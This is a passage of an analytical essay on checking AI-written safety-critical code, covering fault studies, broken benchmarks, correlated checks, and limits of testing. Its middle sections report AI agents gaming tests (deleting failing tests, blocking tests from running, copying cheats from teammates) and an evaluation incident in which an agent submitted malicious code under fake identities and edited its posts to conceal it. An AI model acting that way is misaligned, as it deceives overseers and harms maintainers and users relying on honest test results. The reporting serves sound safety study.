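*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (Umer, 2025), a much smaller experiment, asked five free chatbots for checksum code that fully complied with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules common in safety-critical work. None of the programs complied. They were 52 to 69 lines long and contained between 13 and 67 violations each. The 155 violations broke only 20 of the standard's 226 rules, and three rules accounted for more than half of them. The program with the fewest violations did not compile, so a low violation count is weak evidence that code works. The experiment used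 a single prompt and did not include human-written code for comparison. A reviewer with a static analyser would have found every one of these violations.

Such regular profiles are evidence against the claim that nobody can list the failure modes, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because an analyser can find only the faults it has rules for. Improta and colleagues applied 350 rules to Python, 226 to Java and 258 to C, and would have missed any new kind of fault that only models produce.

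Studies that start from programs known to be faulty avoid this problem. Improta and colleagues cite one by Tambon and others, who sorted buggy model-written functions into categories such as misread instructions, missing corner cases and "hallucinated objects" (references to things that do not exist). New programmers also make the first two kinds of mistake. Hallucinated objects are stranger, but a compiler or the first run of the line usually exposes them.

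Safety engineers can also list failure modes by starting from the system's output, without knowing anything about the code's author. A pump can deliver too much, too little, at the wrong time or not at all, with or without an alarm. A new kind of author can introduce new causes of these failures but not new failure modes, and the list of causes has never been complete for human authors either.

### From single functions to whole systems

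The models in the 2026 study wrote functions that averaged about seven to eleven lines. They had one attempt at each function and could not run the code or see the surrounding program. The study left out one standard category of defect, which covers how parts are combined in a build, because it does not apply to isolated functions. It also did not check whether any function matched its description.

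A coding agent, by contrast, can run the same analysers, read the warnings and delete an unused parameter before anyone sees the code. Some of the study's most common findings are therefore among the easiest for an agent to remove. But an agent that builds a whole system can create faults that no single function contains. If one module sends a volume in millilitres and another reads it as microlitres, the volume will be wrong even though each module may be correct by its own description. Analysing single functions would not have found the fault at Warsaw either, because it lay in an assumption about how aircraft land.

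The models also wrote shorter C functions than humans did, averaging 11 lines against 26. Improta and colleagues think the missing lines contained error handling, edge cases and input checks, though they infer this from the code's size and branching and did not measure it. If they are right, the most serious fault in the generated code may often be missing code, which a static analyser has difficulty flagging. Requirements can help, since a tester who knows that the pump must reject negative volumes will try a negative volume.

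Reviewers can therefore use the function-level profiles as a checklist, but the profiles do not cover everything that could go wrong in a system.

### Code that satisfies its tests without doing the task

No analyser in these studies had a rule for code that passes its tests by a trick. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives the example of an agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug, and measures this tendency with tasks that have no honest solution. In one such task, described in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (Reiter, 2025), the tests require f(2) to equal both 4 and 5. An honest agent would have to fail or report the contradiction, so an agent that passes must have got round the tests. The researchers can therefore count passes instead of guessing at intentions. Reiter also mentions work by Baker and others in which models used system calls to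 prevent the tests from running.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave an agent ordinary programming problems but left the test files open to it, so it could copy the expected answers into its program or edit the tests. They compared three ways to catch this: extra tests hidden from the agent, a check for edited test files, and a second language model that judged the solution. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly. One likely reason is that an agent that makes an honest mistake can fail hidden tests too, so a failure does not show that it cheated.

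For a safety argument, it hardly matters whether an AI cheated deliberately or made a mistake. NIST, the US standards agency, counts an agent's behaviour in an evaluation as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intent, whether or not the agent broke an explicit rule or understood what the evaluator wanted. A dose-calculation routine that returns the right answer for the 20 prescriptions in its test suite and nonsense for the rest is dangerous either way.

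Even occasional gaming of tests by an AI agent can roughly halve the strength of a pass as evidence that the code is correct. As an invented example, suppose that without gaming, a faulty routine passes its tests one time in ten and a correct one always passes. A pass then favours the claim that the routine is correct by 10 to 1. If the agent games the tests in a tenth of the cases where they would have caught the fault, a faulty routine passes 19 times in 100, and a pass favours the claim by only about 5 to 1.

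How often agents cheat like this in normal work is less clear, because both experiments made cheating unusually tempting or easy. Cheating also tends to leave traces. Version control records edits to tests, and a table of 20 answers in the middle of a dose routine is obvious to anyone who reads the code. A team can also keep the test files where the agent cannot change them. Engineers can therefore describe this failure and look for it, provided someone still reads the code as well as the test report.

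### How often AI-written code fails

Much of the public evidence about success rates came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model changes the project's code, and hidden tests determine whether it has solved the problem. OpenAI, which had created the set, abandoned it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required unspecified details, such as the exact name of a new function, and others checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

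These flaws make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found an error that makes them look better. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, which means the models had seen this material in training. Nobody can get a true rate by simply subtracting one error from the other. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

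OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The most worrying for safety are those whose tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while a review led by AI agents did so in only 4.1%.

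Even a sound test suite leaves out things that engineers care about. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers of open-source projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The agents that wrote the changes dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR cautions that, unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so the result does not show a basic limit on what they can do.

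FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, scores code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spent over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would accept. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist covering correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, style and project conventions.

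If a model scored 49% on such a benchmark, the share of its code that fails could still be higher or lower than 51%. The tasks are hard, and a maintainer may reject a change that computes the right answer because the code is untidy. Maintainers also miss faults in changes they accept.

Counts of static-analysis findings have a similar weakness, because adjusting for code length can reverse a comparison. In the 2026 comparison, gpt-oss produced 15% fewer defect findings in C than people did, but its functions were little more than half as long. Dividing the totals by the average lengths gives about 4.7 findings per 100 lines for gpt-oss and 3.0 for people. Neither figure measures how often a pump would deliver the wrong dose, which depends on the volumes that nurses enter.

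The failure rates of AI-written code are unknown, but this is also largely true of human-written code. Rushby's estimate for top-level aviation software was an inference, and it applies to one demanding industry. Human-written software does have decades of use in aircraft, infusion pumps and nuclear reactors, while AI-written software has no record of that length in critical use. Engineers can still estimate the failure rate of a particular program, whoever wrote it, from tests that follow its operational profile.

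### Why the faults arise

When a readable program fails, an engineer can normally trace the failure to a line or group of lines. For example, a pump might stop because the volume overflows a 16-bit integer. It is harder to determine why the model used that integer type, and researchers can only partly explain this.

Improta and colleagues suspect that unused parameters appear because models copy them from the function's first line without using them in the body. In DeepSeek's Java code, 62% of the security findings concerned sensitive data in log files or leftover debugging code, habits that suit a program still under development. Improta and colleagues also cite research by Jesse and others suggesting that simple one-line bugs can be statistically as natural as their corrections. A model that predicts likely text would then have little basis for preferring the correction.

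Sometimes the cause is visible. One task in OpenAI's February audit had tests that required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 added it anyway, and its written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, a web framework. That recall produced the expected answer, but in a project that used a different version, the same kind of recall could produce a call to something that does not exist.

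Simple measures of a program's structure explain little about its flaws. Longer functions have more defects, but after Improta and colleagues corrected for length, none of their measures of complexity or predictability had a correlation above 0.21 with the number of security findings, in code written by people or by any model. A reviewer who reads only the most complicated functions will therefore miss many of the insecure ones.

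How much explanation an auditor needs depends on the task. To repair a fault, engineers have to find it, but they don't need a theory of the model. The British nuclear rule described in the previous section requires more, because an operator who finds many faults must also look for similar ones elsewhere. A pattern such as "accepts a parameter and ignores it" is enough for that search. The missing theory matters more for predicting faults in code that a model has not written yet.

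### What changes with a new model

Improta and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. They used 600 of the tasks on which at least two of the older models had produced several findings of the same type. Some patterns seen in the older models had disappeared. The newer model's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four-fifths as long in C. Its code had 933 defect findings, compared with 947 in the human code, and the mix of defect types was similar.

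Security had improved less. Opus 4.8's code had at least one security finding on 30.2% of the tasks, compared with 22.7% for human code. The difference was clear in Python (28.0% against 15.5%), borderline in C and not significant in Java. Command injection in Python and race conditions in C, both characteristic of the older models' code, were still more common in Opus 4.8's code than in human code.

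On 62.8% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 also produced a finding of the same type that had led the researchers to select the task. They take this as a sign that the problems extend beyond the models they first studied, but they give no matching figure for the human functions, which also had many findings on these tasks. Part of the repetition may come from the tasks themselves, since a function that runs a shell command is likely to trigger a warning about command injection whoever writes it. Where different models do share faults, using one model to check another is less reliable.

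Two models from the same company can also differ. On 1,000 Python tasks, gpt-oss's code triggered more defect warnings than GPT-3.5-turbo's, but fewer of its functions had security weaknesses.

The claim that failures shift with each new model is therefore about half right. This matters because models change faster than researchers can publish. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Many of the benchmark's tasks are broken, but so large a change is hard to attribute to the benchmark alone. Most results in the 2026 comparison describe models that few developers would now choose for new work. A developer who wants to cite a fault profile as evidence should measure the faults of the model version it used. This need not take much work, since Improta and colleagues have published 27,346 test tasks and their analysis tools.

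Updating a model does not change the faults in programs that already exist, such as version 1.0 of a pump's software. But if an agent sends new code to a hospital's scheduling service every night, an update to the model may change the kinds of fault in that code.

### Deliberate harm and chosen conditions

Reasoning from statistics about past faults assumes that nobody is trying to hide faults. An author who wanted a fault to survive would put it where reviewers seldom look and make it act only in circumstances that random tests would almost never hit, such as on one particular date. People have written software of this kind, including the code in Volkswagen's diesel engines that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. Until recently, whether models would do something similar was mostly a theoretical question.

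In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a routine evaluation of hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on simulated computer networks. In 10 of these runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

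The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its limits. AISI does not think this mistake fully explains the behaviour, because agents also behaved this way in runs with adequate instructions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 by invitation only, for defensive security work.

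It is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. AISI was also unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test, and described the evidence so far as mixed. An agent that believed the whole scene was fictional would be less worrying than one that knew it was deceiving a real maintainer.

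In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four other incidents, all from evaluations built by one partner, and said that it also planned to assess the transcripts of the AISI incident. In the four incidents, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation is a natural explanation for those incidents, but it is still unclear whether a similar belief explains the AISI incident.

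The AISI incident shows that a model can write harmful code on purpose, submit it under false pretences and try to cover its tracks, without any instruction to deceive. The incident is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary development, because the agent's task was to break into a network and the malicious code was a means to that end. The agent did not sabotage ordinary software it had been asked to write, such as a pump routine. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

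A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. If a newer model attacked less often in evaluations, it might have improved or only become better at recognising them. This possibility weakens evidence about the model as an author, because a thousand clean sensor routines written in a trial may not predict what it writes when it sees no sign of a test.

Evidence from the finished code is more reliable. A fixed program can behave differently in testing and in real use only if something in its code distinguishes the two, such as a check on the date, the name of the computer or the network connection. Reviewers and analysers can search source code for such checks, whereas nobody can read a hidden trigger in a trained model's learned numbers. A skilled author may still disguise a check as an ordinary mistake. In the AISI case, people stopped the malicious code by examining it, but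 AISI adds that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. An auditor does not have to determine what the model intended. If a dose routine contains a date check that no requirement explains, she can refuse to approve it until the developer removes or justifies the check.

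## Independent checking when models write the code, the tests and the reviews

An auditor who rejects an unexplained date check is examining code that someone else wrote, which is the kind of independence that DO-178C requires. A team that uses models can easily imitate this arrangement by having one session of a model write the pump routine, a second write the tests and a third review both. Three sign-offs are worth more than one only to the extent that each check would catch faults the others miss, which an organisation chart does not show.

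### How correlation removes the gain

Let p₁ be the share of faults that one check misses and p₂ the share that another misses. The checks are statistically independent if learning that one missed a fault tells you nothing about whether the other did. In that case:

P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂

Correlated misses add a second term, in which ρ is the correlation coefficient (0 for independent checks, 1 for equally good checks that always miss together):

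P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

| Correlation ρ | Both miss, if each misses 1 in 10 | Both miss, if each misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.9 in 100 | 101 in a million |
| 0.5 | 5.5 in 100 | about 500 in a million |
| 1 | 10 in 100 | 1,000 in a million |

Correlation between checks matters most when each check rarely misses a fault. If two checks each miss one fault in a thousand, a correlation of only 0.1 makes them about a hundred times as likely to miss the same fault as they would be if they were independent. Two test campaigns that each pass a faulty routine one time in ten multiply the odds from the first section by 100 if they are independent, but by only about 18 if their correlation is 0.5.

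Two checkers can work in isolation and still tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose 90% of faults are ordinary and each checker misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each checker misses 55% of those. Each checker then misses 10% of all faults, but 3.25% of all faults get past both, more than three times the 1% found by multiplying the two 10% rates.

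### Twenty-seven programmers and 48 coding agents

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. The method rests on the assumption that the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system without discussing it among themselves. The program checks simulated radar points against 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

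The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such inputs if the failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two inputs. Several programmers had overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. People who work separately can still have the same gaps.

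Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment in June 2026. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, and asked each model for one version in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of these 69 configurations, 12 failed to deliver the required program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests. They ran the other 48 programs on the million inputs.

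Again, most versions were good. Twenty-seven never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent. The excess was much larger among the 13 Pascal versions, which had 419 such inputs when fewer than three were expected. Using different languages did little to prevent shared failures. In 146 pairs, the two versions were in different languages and each failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

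Most of this overlap came from one mistake about circles. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 1 contains all three, but their circumcircle has a radius of about 5. If the permitted radius is 3, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points do not fit. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems, though not in those from Codex. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification.

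Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 versions and took a vote within each trio. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single versions to 130.99 for trios, and 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. The researchers call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

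The averages make voting look better than it was, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of all single-version failures. Without it, single versions average about 173 failures. Two correct programs can outvote a bad one, but voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three share. The published counts are consistent with a simple model in which 18 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. About 31% of trios contain at least two of these versions and get all 419 wrong, which alone gives an average of 131 failures across all trios. If the 18 had failed equally often but on unrelated inputs, any two of them would have failed together on about 0.2 inputs per million.

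### A less favourable result from twelve models

A month later, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) judged voting less favorably in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. For each group of versions, they calculated how much voting would improve reliability if failures were independent, and then what share of that improvement it delivered.

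Voting realised 0.43 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.44 with five. Average reliability, meaning the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. When all the versions came from one model, voting realised only 0.27 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.24 with five. Mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The most reliable pairing of models had a reliability of 0.97, while the best model alone had 0.98.

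Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same root cause, a rule that used totals for the whole grid and ignored how its values were arranged. So a team that sees two versions fail on different tests cannot conclude that the failures have different causes.

The two studies differ on how much redundancy helps, partly because they used different problems. Nogueira and colleagues dropped 342 problems as too easy and 824 as too hard, and kept those that models often get partly wrong. Ron and colleagues used a single problem that more than half of the versions solved perfectly, so at least two of three randomly chosen versions were usually correct.

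The two studies also used different measures. When a vote cuts 10,469 failures to 419, the average number of failures improves greatly, but the stricter measure shows no improvement because the trio still fails some tests. Based on a rough calculation from Ron and colleagues' counts, the share of the possible gain in their experiment was about 0.36, slightly worse than in the larger study. Their best single programs never failed, so no trio could beat them either. Voting therefore protects buyers who cannot tell which version is best from choosing the worst one, but offers little to buyers who can.

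It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. In the twelve-model study, the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. But an analysis of over 350 models by Kim and others, cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), found that larger and more accurate models made more highly correlated errors. That analysis used mostly multiple-choice questions, and the twelve-model study left out the largest frontier models, so neither settles the question for the agents that companies now use.

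### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

A test suite resembles a second version of the program, because each expected value is another answer to a problem the program also solves. A model that writes both the program and its tests may use the wrong circle in both, which is a common-mode failure like the one in the pump example.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compared the tests that models write with and without faulty code in the conversation. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solved programming tasks, and the researchers kept faulty programs that passed at least half of the reference tests. Each model then wrote tests, either by continuing the conversation that contained the faulty code or by starting a new one with only the task description. Tests from the continued conversations caught 14% of the faults, and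 tests from the new conversations caught 25%.

Line coverage, the usual measure of thoroughness, would not have revealed the difference, since both kinds of suite ran more than 95% of the lines. The difference remained even when Konstantinou and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 question its own work with the code in view. It wrote nearly twice as many tests, but they found fewer faults than the tests it wrote from the description alone.

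If correct programs always pass, correct code is only 1.33 times as likely as faulty code to pass the fresh-start tests, and 1.16 times as likely to pass tests from the same conversation, so a pass is only weak evidence that the code is right. These ratios are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose subtle faults, and a suite would catch more of the obvious ones. But an agent is likely to have removed obvious faults before it calls the work finished.

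Other studies found effects in the same direction. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models wrote tests from buggy code, only 2.98% of the tests failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) adds that for such tests, coverage is a weak indicator of whether they will detect the bug. Writing tests from the specification is better, but *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that deriving expected values from a written specification still does not make the tests reliable. A fresh session removes the influence of the faulty code, but not the model's habits or any ambiguity in the specification.

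### Models as reviewers

A second model may not reliably catch what the tests miss. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten recent agents each review 2,180 finished changes to real Python projects. Half of the changes were wrong, and each wrong one had a correct counterpart by the same author. Seven reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

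Such an approval is weak evidence that a change is correct. A reviewer that accepts 95% of correct changes and 80% of wrong ones distinguishes them about as well as any of the ten reviewers could, and its approval multiplies the odds that a change is correct by about 1.2. The task was harder than an average review, though, because the agents that wrote the changes had already run their own tests and declared every change complete.

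*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with more encouraging results, but only when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's code. The two models wrote programs for 116 contest problems, and the reviewer could rewrite a draft but not run it. Claude's review raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's programs from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's review lowered the pass rate of Claude's programs from 91.4% to 82.8%, and Claude's review of its own programs did not improve its pass rate.

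Claude writing alone did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Claude's review, so the gain from that review could come entirely from Claude being the better programmer rather than from having a second opinion. An independent reviewer should find faults that the code's author cannot, even when the author is the better programmer, but GPT-5.5 broke more of Claude's programs than it repaired.

Song tested whether using a different model as a reviewer helps in itself, with 150 errors planted in 30 documents and programs that Claude had written. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%, still missing more than four in ten. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so capability may again explain the gain. The evidence is also weak. Song is the only author,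 and he excluded one set of sessions because he could not confirm that the records were genuine model output.

A model is a particularly poor judge of its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models and found that they rated patches as more correct, and approved insecure ones more often, when they had written the patches themselves. The effect on approvals was strongest when the patch came from an earlier turn in the same conversation. Reviewing in a fresh session is an easy precaution, though Song found almost no benefit from it.

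Information from outside the model helped more. In their main experiment, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents 280 chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous ones. The agents completed about 95% of requests taken singly but only 51% of the chains. Much of that fall is compounding, since 0.95 to the power of 20 is about 0.36. But mistakes also made later work worse, and a request that built on an undetected mistake failed about twice as often. Completion rose to 59% when hidden tests triggered a single message that verification had failed and the agent got one chance to repair its work. Agents that built on their own verified code did almost as well as on human code, so the problem was unchecked mistakes rather than who had written the code.

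### Agents that can see each other's work

Even agents with different habits can become correlated if they share a workspace. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The experiments used problems from ImpossibleBench, each with a faulty visible test that agents could pass only by using a forbidden trick. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

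When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, every agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Taken at face value, these rates mean that three agents working separately would all cheat about three times in 10,000. If one agent worked first, and the other two saw its accepted cheat whenever it cheated, all three would cheat about six times in 100.

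Agents in teams cheated in 33% of cases even in the first round, when the shared record was still empty, so the record was not the only trigger. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

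Vaid replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer, which approved only one cheat in 172. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway, so catching the cheats did not protect the next piece of work. One explanation is that the rejected code showed a working method for passing an otherwise impossible test. Vaid has not tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

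Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw six neighbours' code, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheats after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without warnings.

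Other results are less worrying. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and impossible tests are rarer in ordinary work. Still, ten agents that can see one another's graded submissions may provide much less evidence than ten independent checks. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see.

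### What human review adds

Human reviewers do not share a model's training, so they may notice problems that no model would. But they also share misconceptions with one another, as the 1986 programmers did, and they spend much of their effort on things other than finding defects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding from Microsoft that only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to potential defects. Reviewers easily spot small mistakes in the changed lines, but ordinary review tools do not show which other parts of the program a change affects. An important change is also easier to miss when it is mixed with changes made for other purposes.

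A single review comment can stop a fatal fault, so the 15% does not mean that review finds few faults. Seemann refers to older research that found code review to be among the more effective ways of catching bugs. In the AISI incident, a human maintainer kept the malicious code out by refusing it. But a signature's value as evidence depends on how much the signer read.

Suppose an engineer can carefully read 200 lines of code an hour. She can read a 40-line dose routine in 12 minutes, but the 40,000 lines an agent writes overnight would take her 200 hours, or five working weeks, and by then the agent may have replaced most of them. If she approves the change after an hour, her approval is evidence about only the 200 lines she has read.

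Records from open-source projects suggest that people have begun to hand over the reading. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, by agents and by people in the same projects. About 71% of those from agents received some recorded review. Of the reviewed ones:

| Who reviewed | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
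|---|---|---|
| Only agents | 57.63% | 52.93% |
| People and agents | 34.29% | 21.86% |
| Only people | 8.08% | 25.21% |

Only about 30% of all agent-written changes had a recorded human review, although maintainers may also have read code without commenting. The bottom row overstates the drop in human involvement, because people took part in 42% of reviews of agent-written changes and 47% of reviews of human-written ones. About a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's changes. An instruction such as "add a test for this" can improve the code even if nobody has checked it.

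People can take longer to review AI-generated code than human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. The extra rounds could be due to more faults in the code, more suspicion from reviewers or poorer explanations from the author. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), practitioners worry that generating a change now takes far less effort than reviewing one, and some projects have responded with rules that allow AI assistance but require disclosure and human accountability. These rules establish who is responsible for a fault, but they don't give reviewers more time to find it.

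### Leaving the code unread

One response is for people to stop reading the code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents are better placed than people to inspect it, because an agent can take in the full file, the tests and the history of every function at once, and applies the same scrutiny at any hour. This is a good argument that agents have more stamina, but the reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment did not tire either, and they could barely tell correct work from incorrect. An agent that finds the same categories of defect as people do may also still miss the particular defects that another model missed.

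Robert C. Martin made a more careful case for not reading the code. In the July 2026 post that Seemann discusses, Martin wrote that not reading it was the only way to benefit from his agents' speed. He had surrounded the agents with unit tests, plain-language test scenarios, quality metrics, coverage requirements and mutation testing, and said this gave him "very high confidence in the code they produce". Seemann notes that Martin has since backed away from using this harness. Seemann had himself dismissed agents that check other agents as an infinite regress. He now sees no inherent barrier to software that models write, test and review, though he does not claim that such a process already beats the human one. He also warns that the most common mistake in test-driven work is leaving out a test.

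Most of the items on Martin's long list could miss the same kind of error, a mistake shared by the program and its tests. Mutation testing, for example, makes small changes to a program and counts how many of them cause a test to fail. This exposes a suite that checks almost nothing. But if the program and its tests both use the circle through three points, the tests will detect every change to that wrong formula, and the suite will get an excellent score. Adding metrics of this kind raises confidence that the code does what its author intended, but doesn't show whether the author intended the right thing.

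The answers in the pharmacist's table from the first section come from outside the model, so a few hundred such cases may be better evidence than thousands of tests that the agent wrote for itself. Those cases would still not reveal the unexplained date check. Someone or something has to examine the code to find it, and a team that cannot read all 40,000 lines can at least read the ones that set the dose.

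## How much failure-free testing can show

Suppose a tester randomly samples prescriptions that nurses enter in practice, runs the pump's dose routine on them, and finds that every answer matches the pharmacist's table. The tester can then use statistics to estimate an upper limit on how often the routine will fail in use. This doesn't require a list of failure modes, because a strange failure counts the same as a familiar one. That makes the method attractive for code whose faults are hard to predict.

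### The bound from n clean tests

Let p be the probability that the routine fails on a randomly chosen prescription. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A poor routine can get lucky, so the tester accepts a small chance a of being fooled, such as 5%, and rules out every p for which n clean tests would be less likely than that. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = a. With confidence 1 − a, therefore:

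p ≤ 1 − a^(1/n)

For large n, this bound is close to 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. Knight and Leveson required each program to pass 200 acceptance tests, which shows with 95% confidence only that it fails on at most 1.5% of inputs. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the worst program that passed this screen failed 10,469 times in a million and had about a one-in-eight chance of passing.

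"95% confidence" means that a program worse than the bound would pass all the tests no more than 5% of the time. As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, this is weaker than a 95% probability that the program meets the bound. The probability that the program meets the bound also depends on what the assessor believed before the tests.

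ONR's limit for a single computer-based safety system is one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free tests (ln(0.01) divided by ln(0.9999)), or 32 days at one test a minute. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same number of tests in a table for the industrial standard IEC 61508. In the table, claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as much failure-free testing.

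For software that runs continuously, testers count failure-free hours instead of demands. Showing with 95% confidence that software meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. The target is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft using a system that meets it still has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

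### Why the highest targets stay out of reach

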